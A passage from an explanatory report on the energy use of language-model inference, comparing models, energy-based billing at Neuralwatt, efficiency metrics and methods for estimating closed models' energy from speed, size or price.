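The largest difference in Cho and colleagues' results comes from the choice of model. With BOAD, the mixture-of-experts model wrote 17% more output tokens than the dense 27B model and processed 19% more tokens in total. But it used 25 kJ per solved task, while the dense model used 124 kJ, about five times as much.

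The dense model solved 10 more of the 500 tasks but used about 9.9 kWh more across all of them, or roughly 1 kWh for each extra solved task. An operator who can reliably test whether a task was solved could run the mixture-of-experts model first and use the dense model only for the failures. That would average about 44 kJ per task, half as much as using the dense model throughout. The average would be somewhat higher if the failures are harder than average.

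The gap may be narrower on a busy server. *Where Do the Joules Go?* found about a 3.6-fold difference in energy per token for a similar pair of models at their most efficient settings.

Neuralwatt, a company that hosts open-weight models, published a comparison of three much larger ones in August 2026. It drew on 24 hours of energy data from its own service. It also gave each model the same job, analysing that energy data, and reported the total for each session:

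| Model | Active parameters | Energy per 1,000 output tokens, relative to GLM 5.2 | Energy for the shared job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 104 billion | 3.6 | 0.32 kWh |
| GLM 5.2 | 40 billion | 1 | 0.17 kWh |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 13 billion | 0.19 | 0.007 kWh |

K3 used 3.6 times as much energy per output token as GLM 5.2, but only 1.9 times as much on the job. If the daily averages applied to this session, K3 must have written about half as many tokens as GLM 5.2. The pattern differed across the whole service because K3 made far more requests per session than the other models. But customers choose different models for different work, and often give small jobs to the smaller ones, so the averages don't compare the models on the same work.

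Each model did the job only once, and the results were not equally good. Neuralwatt's author preferred K3's report. GLM's had the most data but wasn't fully normalised, and V4 Flash's left parts of the task incomplete. The author thought either cheaper model could have reached the same point with more time and effort. To match K3's energy use, GLM would have to use about 1.9 times as much energy as it did, and V4 Flash about 46 times as much.

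The models also ran on different GPUs (H200, B200 and B300) with different amounts of cache. Neuralwatt, which sells access to all three models, thinks the models explain much more of the difference than the hardware does. That is plausible for the gap between K3 and V4 Flash, but the gap between K3 and GLM is small enough that using the same hardware or repeating the run could change it a good deal.

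### Intelligence per watt

A different way to combine quality and energy is intelligence per watt, which Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligence per Watt*, proposed in November 2025:

Intelligence per watt = average accuracy / average power during inference

The researchers tested more than 20 models, all with up to 20 billion active parameters, on about a million chat and reasoning questions. Each question took a single call, and the hardware handled one question at a time. The best combination of model and local hardware scored 5.3 times as high in 2025 as in 2023. Better models contributed a factor of 3.1 and better hardware a factor of 1.7. In total, 88.7% of the questions could be answered by at least one of the small models.

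Power is the rate at which a machine uses energy, so intelligence per watt ignores how long an answer takes. A machine that draws half the power but takes four times as long has twice the intelligence per watt at the same accuracy, but it uses twice the energy. Saad-Falcon and colleagues therefore also report accuracy per joule, which is accuracy divided by energy, or the inverse of energy per correct answer. Accuracy per joule improved 18-fold from 2023 to 2025, while intelligence per watt improved 5.3-fold, mainly because the newer hardware is also faster.

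The two measures can rank machines in opposite orders. Saad-Falcon and colleagues ran MiniMax-M2.5, a large open-weight model, on 80 command-line tasks. They used a server with eight H100 GPUs and a Mac Studio, which ran a compressed version of the model:

| | Eight H100 GPUs | Mac Studio (M4 Max) |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 39.7% | 37.5% |
| Average power | 1,151 W | 295 W |
| Time per task | 2.0 s | 22.3 s |
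| Energy per task | 2.30 kJ | 6.58 kJ |
| Accuracy per kilowatt | 0.345 | 1.271 |
| Energy per solved task | 5.8 kJ | 17.5 kJ |

The Mac has 3.7 times the intelligence per watt but uses three times as much energy per solved task. On the same GPUs, GPT-OSS 120B used 10.1 kJ per solved task and Kimi K2.5 used 12.4 kJ.

The absolute figures are doubtful. Two seconds is very short for an agent to complete a multi-step command-line task, so the times may be for single model calls, or may be the total time divided among tasks that ran together. The H100s also averaged only 144 W each, so they were mostly idle. Running more tasks at once on the H100 server would probably widen its advantage in energy per task.

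An iPhone 16 Pro did better than the Mac on both measures, but by very different margins. Running a 4-bit version of Qwen3-4B, the phone used 350 J per question and the Mac used 840 J. The phone used about half as much energy per correct answer. Its intelligence per watt was about 22 times as high, based on the accuracy and power that Saad-Falcon and colleagues report, although a figure in their table implies it was only 7 times as high. The margins differ because the phone took 37 seconds per question and the Mac took 3.5.

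## What changes when a service charges by energy instead of tokens?

Most companies that host open-weight models charge by the token. Neuralwatt, whose comparison of K3, GLM 5.2 and V4 Flash appears above, also lets customers pay for the electricity their requests use. When it opened its service in March 2026, Neuralwatt set a flat rate of $5 per kilowatt-hour for every model:

Bill = kilowatt-hours assigned to the customer's requests × $5

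Customers can choose token prices instead. Subscriptions start at $20 a month. *@aliou/pi-neuralwatt* (aliou, 2026), a user-made add-on for a coding agent, treats a subscription as an energy quota, with prepaid credits as a top-up.

Neuralwatt's front page still advertised the $5 rate in June 2026, though the rate may have changed since. The company's review of the first half of the year, *Scaling AI Responsibly* (2026), describes energy pricing as part of the service. Neuralwatt has also introduced Flex, which takes 35% off standard rates for work that can wait, but the announcement doesn't specify whether energy billing qualifies. A November price listing, modelcompare.dev's *neuralwatt* (2026), covers only token prices.

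### What the $5 pays for

At the EIA prices given earlier, the $5 rate is 52 times what US industrial customers pay for electricity and 35 times the commercial price. Households also pay far less; Base Power's *Energy + One Battery*, a plan for Texas homes, charges 13.8 cents per kilowatt-hour. At these prices, at least 97% of the $5 has to cover hardware, staff, idle time and any profit.

Whether a price of $5 per kilowatt-hour covers the hardware depends on how much power the seller can bill for. Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* gives an H100's rating as 700 watts, or up to about 1,500 watts including the rest of the server and data centre. A seller running an H100 at full power would therefore earn $3.50 an hour by billing only for the chip, or up to about $7.50 by billing for everything. Sacra's *Nonprofit-backed Voltage Park pricing edge* reports H100 rentals from $1.99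 an hour, which a seller would recover by billing for an average of 398 watts.

A busy GPU can draw less than that. Verma's H100 drew 259 watts with 64 requests running together, and billing for that energy would bring in $1.30 an hour. Applying Google's multiplier of 1.7 for the rest of the system would raise the revenue to $2.20 an hour, just above the rent. Neuralwatt's launch announcement doesn't specify which equipment the billed kilowatt-hours include.

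*Bits-to-Watts*, an economics paper, works in the other direction, using the rental prices of more than 75 types of cloud computer to estimate what their users are implicitly willing to pay for electricity. A crude version of that calculation for the $1.99 rental gives $2.84 per kilowatt-hour at 700 watts and $1.33 at 1,500 watts. Neuralwatt's rate is higher than both, as it should be if it also has to cover software, staff and hours of low demand.

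### One customer's month

A paying customer published a 30-day comparison in mid-2026. Coinerella's *Neural What?* lists the energy bill for each model beside what Neuralwatt's token prices would have charged for the same use:

| Model | Energy bill | Token bill | Token ÷ energy | Input from the cache |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.7 Code | $30.41 | $174.13 | 5.7 | 92% |
| Kimi K2.6 | $23.98 | $119.09 | 5.0 | 92% |
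| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | $4.67 | $24.42 | 5.2 | 1% |
| Qwen3.6-35B "fast" | $2.00 | $41.56 | 20.8 | 9% |
| GLM-5.2 | $1.03 | $4.72 | 4.6 | 86% |
| Kimi K2.6 (second entry) | $0.19 | $0.57 | 3.0 | 4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | $0.02 | $0.12 | 4.8 | not given |
| Total | $62.30 | $364.61 | 5.9 | |

The customer used about 12.5 kWh, which would cost $1.20 to $1.80 at average US industrial and commercial electricity prices. The two price lists differ by a factor of almost six for the same work on the same servers.

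Inflated token prices are unlikely to explain this customer's savings from energy billing. Neuralwatt's front page listed GLM-5.2 at $1.40 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens. Decart, another seller, charges $1.20 and $4.00, so switching to its token prices would save the customer far less than energy billing did.

The share of cached input doesn't explain the pattern either, since Qwen3.6-35B-A3B saved about as much with 1% cached as the Kimi models did with 92%. The split between input and output probably matters more. To compare the two systems for one type of token, a token price can be converted to the energy that would cost the same at $5 per kilowatt-hour:

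Break-even joules per token = 0.72 × (price in dollars per million tokens)

Cho and colleagues measured this same Qwen model on a B200, and modelcompare.dev lists Neuralwatt's November token prices for the fast version:

| Qwen3.6-35B | Token price per million | Break-even energy per token | Measured energy per token | Token price ÷ energy price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New input | $0.29 | 0.21 J | 0.0064 J | 33 |
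| Output | $1.15 | 0.83 J | 0.66 J | 1.3 |

On these figures, energy billing saves a lot on input and little on output. A customer would save a factor of 20.8 with about 170 new input tokens per output token, and a factor of 5.2 with about 15. The listing marks the model's Flex version, but not its fast version, as capable of reasoning. The fast version therefore probably has thinking turned off and writes less, which would fit the customer's results. The calculation is rough because Cho and colleagues probably ran one call at a time, and Neuralwatt may bill for more than the GPU's energy.

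The comparison gives little information about Neuralwatt's own costs. Spheron (2026) lists Moonshot's price for cached K2.7 Code input as $0.19 per million tokens. If Neuralwatt charged the same for cached input, along with its November prices of $0.95 for new input and $4.00 for output, a customer's energy bill for that model would be roughly 5 to 6.5 cents per million tokens, assuming 30 to 175 input tokens per output token. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K2.5/K2.6/K2.7-Code 1T · Performance per Dollar* estimates that serving this family of models costs 5.8 cents per million tokens with about 1,203 simultaneous requests and 70.5 cents with about 27. Cached input should make an agent's tokens cheaper to serve than those in the test. Neuralwatt could therefore be making a profit or subsidising new customers.

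The customer also hit limits on simultaneous requests and sometimes found the service slower than a previous provider. Large batches might partly explain both the low bill and the slow replies. Coinerella guessed that the service was slow because it was still growing.

### Who gains and who loses

Agents with long cached histories usually pay less under energy billing. In the average coding run priced earlier, cached input made up 59% of the bill at K3's token prices but 8% of the energy. The savings would be much smaller where the cache discount is already very large, as with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Losing the cache raises the customer's bill under both systems, and Neuralwatt often sees this happen when plugins add data to the start of a request.

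For users who need long outputs, whether energy billing is cheaper than token billing depends on how busy the server is. The Flex price for Qwen3.8 27B implies a standard price of $3.20 per million output tokens, and at that price the two methods cost the same when the model uses 2.3 J per output token. Cho and colleagues measured 3.5 J for the similar Qwen3.6-27B, so energy billing would cost about 50% more for output if the server handled one call at a time. On a full server, where a model of this size uses 0.15 to 0.31 J per output token, energy billing would be 7 to 15 times cheaper.

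Small models are cheap under either system. At $5 per kilowatt-hour, the analysis job that Neuralwatt gave to three models would cost $1.60 with K3, $0.85 with GLM 5.2 and 3.5 cents with V4 Flash. But users of small models don't necessarily save the most by switching, because the gap in token prices between large and small models can be wider than the gap in energy use. In Neuralwatt's data, K3 used about 19 times as much energy per output token as V4 Flash, but its token prices are 21 times as high for new input and 54 times as high for output.

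Energy billing also changes who pays for empty hardware. Wickham's estimates for an eight-GPU server running K3, with the load correction described earlier, put its cost at about $23,000 a month. The table assumes that the token seller earns $0.49 per million tokens, the average for the 42-call session, and that the energy seller bills for all the power the server and building draw:

| Load | Monthly revenue, token billing | Monthly revenue, energy billing | What energy customers pay per million tokens |
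|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $61,000 | $57,000 | $0.46 |
| 75% | $46,000 | $47,000 | $0.51 |
| 50% | $30,000 | $37,000 | $0.60 |
| 25% | $15,000 | $27,000 | $0.87 |

At 25% load, token billing brings in less than the server costs. Energy billing still covers the cost because customers pay nearly twice as much per token as at full load. A seller that paid for the idle power itself would recover less. The table also suggests that K3 customers on a busy server would pay about the same under both systems, so Coinerella's sixfold saving may not apply to other models.

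A customer paying a flat rate per kilowatt-hour would be charged about 54% more for the same tokens on an H100 than on the newer B200, based on the median energy saving in *Where Do the Joules Go?* Under token billing, the seller would pay for the extra energy.

### Can a seller earn more by wasting energy?

A seller that charges by energy earns more when the same work uses more energy. If Neuralwatt had used 10% more energy on Coinerella's requests, it would have billed another $6.23 and paid 12 to 18 cents for the extra electricity. Under token billing, it would have paid for the extra electricity without billing any more.

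Charging by energy also weakens the reward for efficiency. Neuralwatt reports that its software raised throughput by 33% on a cluster of H100s while using less peak power. Under token billing, a seller with enough customers could turn that into 33% more revenue. At a flat rate per kilowatt-hour, a full data centre with a fixed power supply earns no more however many tokens it produces. In Neuralwatt's tests with the cooling company ZutaCore, server power fell by 18% to 19%. A company that bills by energy would lose about that share of its revenue from each server unless it used the spare power to serve more customers.

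Competition limits this, because customers can leave if their bills rise. It works best when they compare the total cost of a task rather than the rate alone, since a seller charging $4 per kilowatt-hour and using 30% more energy is more expensive than one charging $5. Neuralwatt's token prices also limit what energy billing can cost, but Coinerella's energy use could rise almost sixfold before token billing became cheaper.

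Energy figures for each request also help customers notice waste. Neuralwatt's *What We Shared at ClawShop* describes replies that report energy in kilojoules, power in watts and token speed. A customer who regularly sends the same prompt could notice a sudden rise in energy use, although a change in the server's load would look much the same. Steady waste would be harder to spot, and it may not slow replies. *Magneton*, from the University of Washington research group SyFI, presents a tool that compares the energy different programs use for the same calculation, and explains that two operations can look identical in a speed test while one wastes energy.

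Neuralwatt has its own reason to avoid waste, because it sells power-saving software to data-centre operators and would look bad if its service were inefficient. It lets customers cap spending for each key, session or agent, but these limits don't reduce the energy each request uses.

Token billing gives a seller with spare capacity less reason to keep old text in the cache, because the seller earns ten times as much from a K3 input token when it misses the cache as when it hits. Energy billing also has this problem, since a miss uses more energy, but it charges customers less when they choose a more efficient model or get it to write less.

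### Can a customer check the bill?

*pi-neuralwatt* (tedewaard, 2026) describes an add-on that shows the number of requests, the energy and the estimated cost for each day. A customer can check the arithmetic by multiplying the energy by the rate, which should give the charge. But those readings come from Neuralwatt, as do the quota figures in a similar tool, *feat(neuralwatt): add Neuralwatt provider plugin* (hungps, 2026).

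An ordinary electricity customer has a stronger option, which is to calculate the bill from their own meters and compare it with the utility's. Schneider Electric's *Energy Billing Module operation*, a manual for energy-management software, lists this as "shadow billing". A customer of a hosted model can't do this because they can't put a meter on the seller's server. The bill also depends on the seller's rule for dividing a batch's energy among its requests, and an honest seller using a different rule could arrive at a different amount.

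If a model's weights are open, a customer can roughly check an energy bill by renting the same type of GPU and running the same prompts one at a time. The public tool from Saad-Falcon and colleagues records the energy each query uses, sampling every 50 milliseconds. This setup should use more energy per token than a busy commercial server, so a higher figure on the bill would be a reason to question it. A lower figure would be weak evidence that the bill is accurate, because batching alone changed Verma's result by a factor of 47. The check is also impractical for a model with a trillion parameters.

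Customers could repeat Cho and colleagues' regression on their own logs to see how closely the reported energy follows the token counts. If the reported energy followed a fixed formula exactly, at both busy and quiet hours, the seller would probably be calculating it from tokens instead of measuring it.

Several organisations have endorsed or adopted Neuralwatt's approach, but that doesn't test its meters. Neuralwatt reports that the Green Web Foundation recognised it as an example of a transparent and sustainable service. It also worked with Hugging Face on the AI Energy Score. According to Neuralwatt (2026), each reply since June 2026 has included a carbon figure based on live grid data. Any error in the energy reading would carry over into that figure. None of these announcements mentions an outside audit of the energy that customers pay for.

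Few other services offer a comparison. GreenPT (2026), an AI company that uses renewable infrastructure, announced a partnership with Neuralwatt to show energy use, but the announcement doesn't describe billing by the kilowatt-hour. Parasail, another inference company, also uses Neuralwatt's energy data, so neither company provides an independent check. Melious' *Pricing* describes a subscription balance called "energy", which appears to be an internal currency. Invisible Web's *Energy-First Cloud*, an undated preview site, advertises general computing priced by the joule.

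A shared format for reporting energy would make such services easier to compare. Under a draft posted by mrchrisadams, sellers would report energy with each reply and label the source of the figure, for example as "measured". The draft's example converts 1,500 joules to 0.000417 watt-hours, which is a thousand times too small. Customers can catch a mistake like that because the reply gives both units, but they could not tell whether the 1,500 joules was right.

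An auditor with access to the data centre could add up the energy billed to all customers and compare it with the site's electricity meter. A billed total higher than the metered total would be clear evidence of overcharging. To check one customer's share, the auditor would also need the seller's rule for dividing each batch's energy among its requests and a record of which requests ran together.

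## Can price or speed stand in for energy when a model cannot be measured?

Users of a closed model, or of an open-weight model on someone else's servers, can see its price, token counts and response speed, but not the hardware that runs it. Heatmap News' *Which AI Models Use the Most Energy?* (2026) reports that no AI company has published how much energy one of its models uses compared with another. Google's figure of 0.24 Wh per Gemini prompt doesn't distinguish between the models in the app. Researchers therefore measure open-weight models on known GPUs and use the results to convert speed, size or price into an energy estimate for a system they can't measure.

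### Speed

A busy GPU draws roughly constant power, so the time a job takes should indicate how much energy it uses. In *This Is Taking Too Long*, Krupp, Banwari and colleagues (2026) tried estimating energy from time for two small models, Mistral 7B and Mistral NeMo. Customers can download both or use them through an API, a connection to the developer's own servers.

The researchers ran 100 prompts on six types of GPU, eight prompts at a time, and recorded the time and energy. They then timed the same prompts through the API. Their formula is:

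Energy of the API run = average power of the local GPU × time the API takes

To decide which GPU to use in the formula, they looked for one with a similar time per token. Dividing their total times by their token counts gives:

| Time per token | Mistral 7B | Mistral NeMo |
|---|---|---|
| Older GPUs (three A100 versions) | 8.1–8.8 ms | 11.0–12.2 ms |
| Newer GPUs (two H100 versions and the H200) | 4.8–5.6 ms | 6.1–7.1 ms |
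| API, free and paid | 6.5–6.6 ms | 6.6–7.3 ms |

NeMo's API times match those of the newer GPUs well, while Mistral 7B's fall between the two groups. Krupp and colleagues chose the lower-power PCIe version of the H100 for both models, though they acknowledge that similar times don't prove which GPU Mistral uses. They multiplied the API's token count by the H100's energy per token, so the API's speed affected only the choice of GPU. For Mistral 7B on the free API, this gave 101 Wh for about 111,000 tokens, or 3.3 J per token. The time formula would give 117 Wh.

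Either figure is probably much too high for a commercial service. Verma measured 0.32 J per output token for a model of similar size on an H100 with 16 requests, and 0.10 J with 64. Krupp and colleagues' local H100 produced only about 180 tokens per second from a batch of eight. Their measurements imply that it drew 585 watts, though it is rated at 400. Measured power exceeded the rating for all six cards, so the measuring software probably counted other equipment or applied a multiplier for cooling.

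A larger problem is that a customer can't see the batch size. Suppose a GPU draws 400 watts and sends one customer 155 tokens per second. Each token takes 2.6 J if that customer is alone, but 0.04 J if the GPU is also serving 63 others at the same speed. The first customer sees the same speed in both cases.

A faster service can use more energy per token than a slower one. A small model is usually faster than a large one and uses less energy, but a seller can also make the same model faster by running smaller batches or using more GPUs, both of which usually raise energy per token. *EnergyLens*, a paper on predicting the energy model servers use, found that the fastest setting and the most energy-efficient one differed in over 20% of the configurations it tested.

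A server's total throughput is a better guide to energy use than the speed one customer sees, because it already accounts for batch size. *Energy Use of AI Inference* estimates throughput for models with more than 200 billion parameters on an H100 server and calculates a median of 0.34 Wh per query, with the middle half of its estimates between 0.18 and 0.67 Wh. The paper argues that many public estimates are too high because they extrapolate from small benchmarks and miss the energy saved by large-scale serving. Outsiders still have to guess the throughput of a closed service, which is why even the middle half of the estimates spans a factor of 3.7.

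### CLEER: matching closed models to open ones

The most extensive attempt to estimate closed models' energy from their speed is CLEER, short for Closed-model Latent Energy Estimation Range. Sustainable AI Group, a research and advisory company, released it on 29 September 2026. The method has four steps:

1. Measure more than 20 open-weight models, from 20 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, while varying the hardware, the batch size and the way the server divides up the model. The tests covered over 2,400 runs and 425 million tokens.
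2. Match each closed model to the open-weight models whose observed performance is closest.
3. Use the measured power curves of those open-weight models to estimate the closed model's energy per token.
4. Give the result as a distribution, since several open-weight models and server settings could fit the same speed.

Testing many batch sizes clearly improves on Krupp and colleagues' use of a single one. But the match still assumes that the closed model runs on similar hardware, software and load. If Anthropic or OpenAI has found a much more efficient way to serve its models, a comparison with open-weight models wouldn't reveal it.

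Sustainable AI Group's *CLEER Dashboard* gives every model the same number of tokens, using typical sessions from public records of chats and coding agents. The main findings are:

- The choice of model can change the energy of the same workload by more than 30 times.
- Large models such as Anthropic's Opus use nearly four times as much energy on average as lighter ones such as Haiku.
- A typical agent session uses 27 times as much energy as a typical chat with the same model, and a heavy one over 100 times as much.
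- In about one in five comparisons, the cheaper model has the higher estimated energy.

The dashboard compares models at equal token counts, so its energy gaps don't reflect differences in output length. Thinking models can differ severalfold in how much they write on the same question, so the energy gap on a real task could be much wider or narrower than the one on the dashboard.

The finding about price also compares price with estimated rather than measured energy. The 27-fold gap between agent and chat sessions depends less on the matching, because both use the same model and the gap mostly reflects how many tokens each kind of session contains.

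The dashboard's absolute figures include the rest of the server, idle capacity and cooling. The default PUE of 1.45, which users can change, makes them 33% higher than Google's 1.09 would.

Estimating Gemini's energy use requires a different method because it runs on Google's own chips, whose energy use outsiders have no tool to measure. Sustainable AI Group starts from Google's published energy figure and adjusts it for each model's observed performance, the chips' power and assumptions about how Google runs them. It then estimates the range with Monte Carlo simulation, repeating the calculation many times with random values for the uncertain inputs. A comparison between Gemini and Claude therefore depends on two sets of assumptions and is less reliable than one between Claude and GPT.

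No closed model has a published measurement that could confirm its CLEER estimate. Saporiti (2026) stresses in *Uno studio ha stimato i consumi e le emissioni dell'intelligenza artificiale* that the figures are estimates rather than measurements. Boris Gamazaychikov, the company's chief executive, told Heatmap News that he hopes developers who think the figures are wrong will publish data to prove it. Until they do, a 20% gap between two competing models means very little, though a fourfold gap between large and small models is believable.

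### Size

When a model's size is public, a formula can replace the stopwatch. Vartziotis, Kosteli and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Watt-hours*, offer a simple version for H100-class GPUs:

Energy per output token = 0.52 picojoules × 6 × number of parameters

One estimate of the energy per output token multiplies the model's parameter count by 6, the approximate number of arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, and by 0.52 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), the energy of one operation. By this estimate, a 70-billion-parameter model would use about 0.22 J per output token. A fuller version adds the energy of moving data to and from the GPU's memory.

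The researchers compared the fuller version with measurements from *From Prompts to Power* (2025), which ran open-weight models on cloud GPUs. Each request had 500 input and 500 output tokens. The last column adds the simple formula's result for the same requests, calculated from the researchers' constants:

| Parameters | Measured | Fuller version | Simple formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 33 J | 42 J (+27%) | 27 J (−18%) |
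| 24 billion | 95 J | 117 J (+23%) | 82 J (−13%) |
| 70 billion | 645 J | 615 J (−5%) | 240 J (−63%) |
| 72 billion | 840 J | 615 J (−27%) | 247 J (−71%) |

A new user should expect larger errors than the fuller version's 5% to 27%, because the researchers tuned its constants to the same study. The simple formula predicts about a third of the measured energy for the two largest models. Those two models also show a limit of any size-based method, since they differ by 3% in size but 30% in measured energy.

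Batch size is a problem here too. For Qwen3-8B, the simple formula gives 0.025 J per output token, which is a quarter of what Verma measured in a batch of 64 requests and about a 190th of the figure for a single request. The formula counts the energy of the arithmetic but not the energy the GPU uses while it waits for data.

The simple formula also assigns more energy to input tokens than to output tokens. It calculates the input figure by multiplying the output figure by 1.2 for prompts of up to 2,048 tokens, and by as much as 4.0 for prompts over 10,240. These multipliers are assumptions, and they contradict the measurements described earlier, in which an output token uses far more energy than a new input token.

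The effect is easy to see on Cho and colleagues' average coding-agent run with Qwen3.6-27B, using the multiplier for long prompts:

| | Simple formula | Measured coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 new input tokens | 33.7 kJ | 3.4 kJ |
| 2.59 million cached input tokens | not counted | 5.3 kJ |
| 15,400 output tokens | 1.3 kJ | 54.1 kJ |
| Total | 35.0 kJ | 62.8 kJ |

The totals differ by less than a factor of two, but only because the formula's input figure is ten times too high and its output figure is about 40 times too low. A developer who relied on the formula would try to save energy by shortening prompts, when shortening the output would save far more. If the developer also counted cached tokens as ordinary input, the total would be about 908 kJ.

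Mixture-of-experts models add another uncertainty, which Vartziotis and colleagues list among the limits of their method. The estimate for Kimi K3 is 8.7 J per output token based on its total parameters and 0.32 J based on its active ones. Neither estimate is right on its own, because energy depends on both counts.

### The Vals AI estimates

The open-source estimator EcoLogits uses both total and active parameters. RESET's *Ecologits Estimates Resource Consumption of Language Models* reports that, for closed models, it combines a relationship measured on open-weight models with leaks and guesses about size, and gives a minimum and a maximum.

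Vals AI, a company that tests models on professional tasks, used EcoLogits only for open-weight models, to avoid guessing at architecture. Fowler, Almatov and Fein (2026), in *Vals Environmental Impacts Report*, took the average number of output tokens each model wrote on the Vals Index, a set of long agent tasks in fields such as finance, coding and law. They scaled this up to all 2,157 tasks. Some of their results, with energy per task added by division, are:

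| Model | Full run | Per task |
|---|---|---|
| Ling 3.0 Flash | 23.8 kWh | 11 Wh |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 139.7 kWh | 65 Wh |
| GLM-5.2 | 328.2 kWh | 152 Wh |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 459.6 kWh | 213 Wh |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, August version | 869.0 kWh | 403 Wh |
| Kimi K3 | 1,700 kWh | 790 Wh |

K3 had the highest accuracy of the open-weight models, at 57%, and V4 Flash was only four points behind with a twelfth of the estimated energy. The energy difference is large enough to remain despite considerable error, but the estimates assume particular hardware and leave out new input, cached input and prefill, which could be more than half of an agent's energy on a busy server.

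Neuralwatt's metered data provide a rough check. On its shared analysis job, K3 used 46 times as much energy as V4 Flash and 1.9 times as much as GLM 5.2, while the Vals AI ratios are 12 and 5. Neuralwatt's comparison covers only one job, so the disagreement doesn't show which figures are better, but it suggests that a ratio from either source could be off by a factor of three or four on a different task.

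### Price

Wickham estimated the energy of closed models from their price by converting the K3 estimate into 0.20 kWh per dollar and applying that rate to all spending, which gave a total of about 1,200 kWh over six months. Correcting the load error described earlier lowers the rate to about 0.15 kWh per dollar and the total to about 860 kWh. The method assumes that sellers price models rationally, which Wickham concedes is "probably not very reasonable".

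One weakness of estimating energy from price is that sellers charge different prices for the same model. The 42-call session costs between 16 and 54 cents across the K3 sellers on OpenRouter. At 0.15 kWh per dollar, that would be 24 Wh from the cheapest seller and 81 Wh from the most expensive, for identical tokens. Sellers' energy use does differ, but nothing suggests that it varies with their prices. Krupp and colleagues found that the free and paid versions of Mistral's API took almost the same time (718 and 727 seconds for Mistral 7B), so they probably run on similar hardware, yet an estimate based on price would give the free version no energy use at all.

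Two tasks can also cost the same and use very different amounts of energy. The first task below is Cho and colleagues' average agent run, and the second is an invented set of hard questions that need long thinking. Prices are K3's, and the energy comes from the coefficients for the 27B model, so only the comparison between the columns is meaningful:

| | Agent with a long history | Long thinking |
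|---|---|---|
| New input | 100,000 | 20,000 |
| Cached input | 2,590,000 | 0 |
| Output | 15,400 | 83,200 |
| Price | $1.31 | $1.31 |
| Energy, one call at a time | 63 kJ | 293 kJ |
| Energy, output at 0.25 J per token | 12.5 kJ | 21.5 kJ |

The thinking task uses 4.7 times as much energy when the server handles one call at a time, and 1.7 times as much when output takes as little energy as it does in a large batch. Wickham's K3 rate comes from coding agents, so it should work better for other coding agents than for chats or mathematics.

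Price tracks energy more closely for some pairs of models than for others. K3's output price is 3.3 times Neuralwatt's price for GLM 5.2, close to the 3.6-fold difference in measured energy per output token. But the price gap between K3 and V4 Flash is nearly three times as wide as the energy gap.

An estimate based on price also depends on when the buyer checks the price. Fowler and colleagues found that K3 cost nearly 15 times as much per output token as DeepSeek V4 Pro. At DeepSeek's peak price in September, K3 cost only 3.8 times as much. Fowler and colleagues also describe the two models' footprints as roughly the same, although in their full-run figures K3 used two to four times as much energy as V4 Pro, depending on the version.

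### Choosing a stand-in

The right choice depends on the decision and on what the buyer can find out:

| Purpose | Stand-in | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing dense open-weight models before buying GPUs | Size, with memory traffic included | About 30% near the conditions used for tuning, several-fold elsewhere |
| Comparing closed models | Speed matched to many open-weight tests, as in CLEER | Unknown, because no measurements exist to check it |
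| Estimating the energy of one hosted request | Speed, if the batch size is known | Tenfold or more without the batch size |
| Estimating a year's total from a bill | Price | About threefold, and more for unusual token mixes |

For an open-weight model, renting a GPU and measuring energy at a plausible batch size is better than using any of these substitutes. If that is too expensive, size is the best substitute, provided that the formula treats input and output separately. Price is the easiest to use and the hardest to justify, but a threefold error is acceptable for some questions. Wickham wanted to know whether coding agents used much electricity compared with a house that uses about 21,500 kWh a year. The corrected estimate for the agents is about 1,600 kWh a year, or 8% of the house's use. If that estimate is wrong by a factor of three in either direction, the agents use between 3% and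 23% as much as the house, which is still far less. The same error would make the estimate useless for choosing between two models whose energy use differs by a factor of two.
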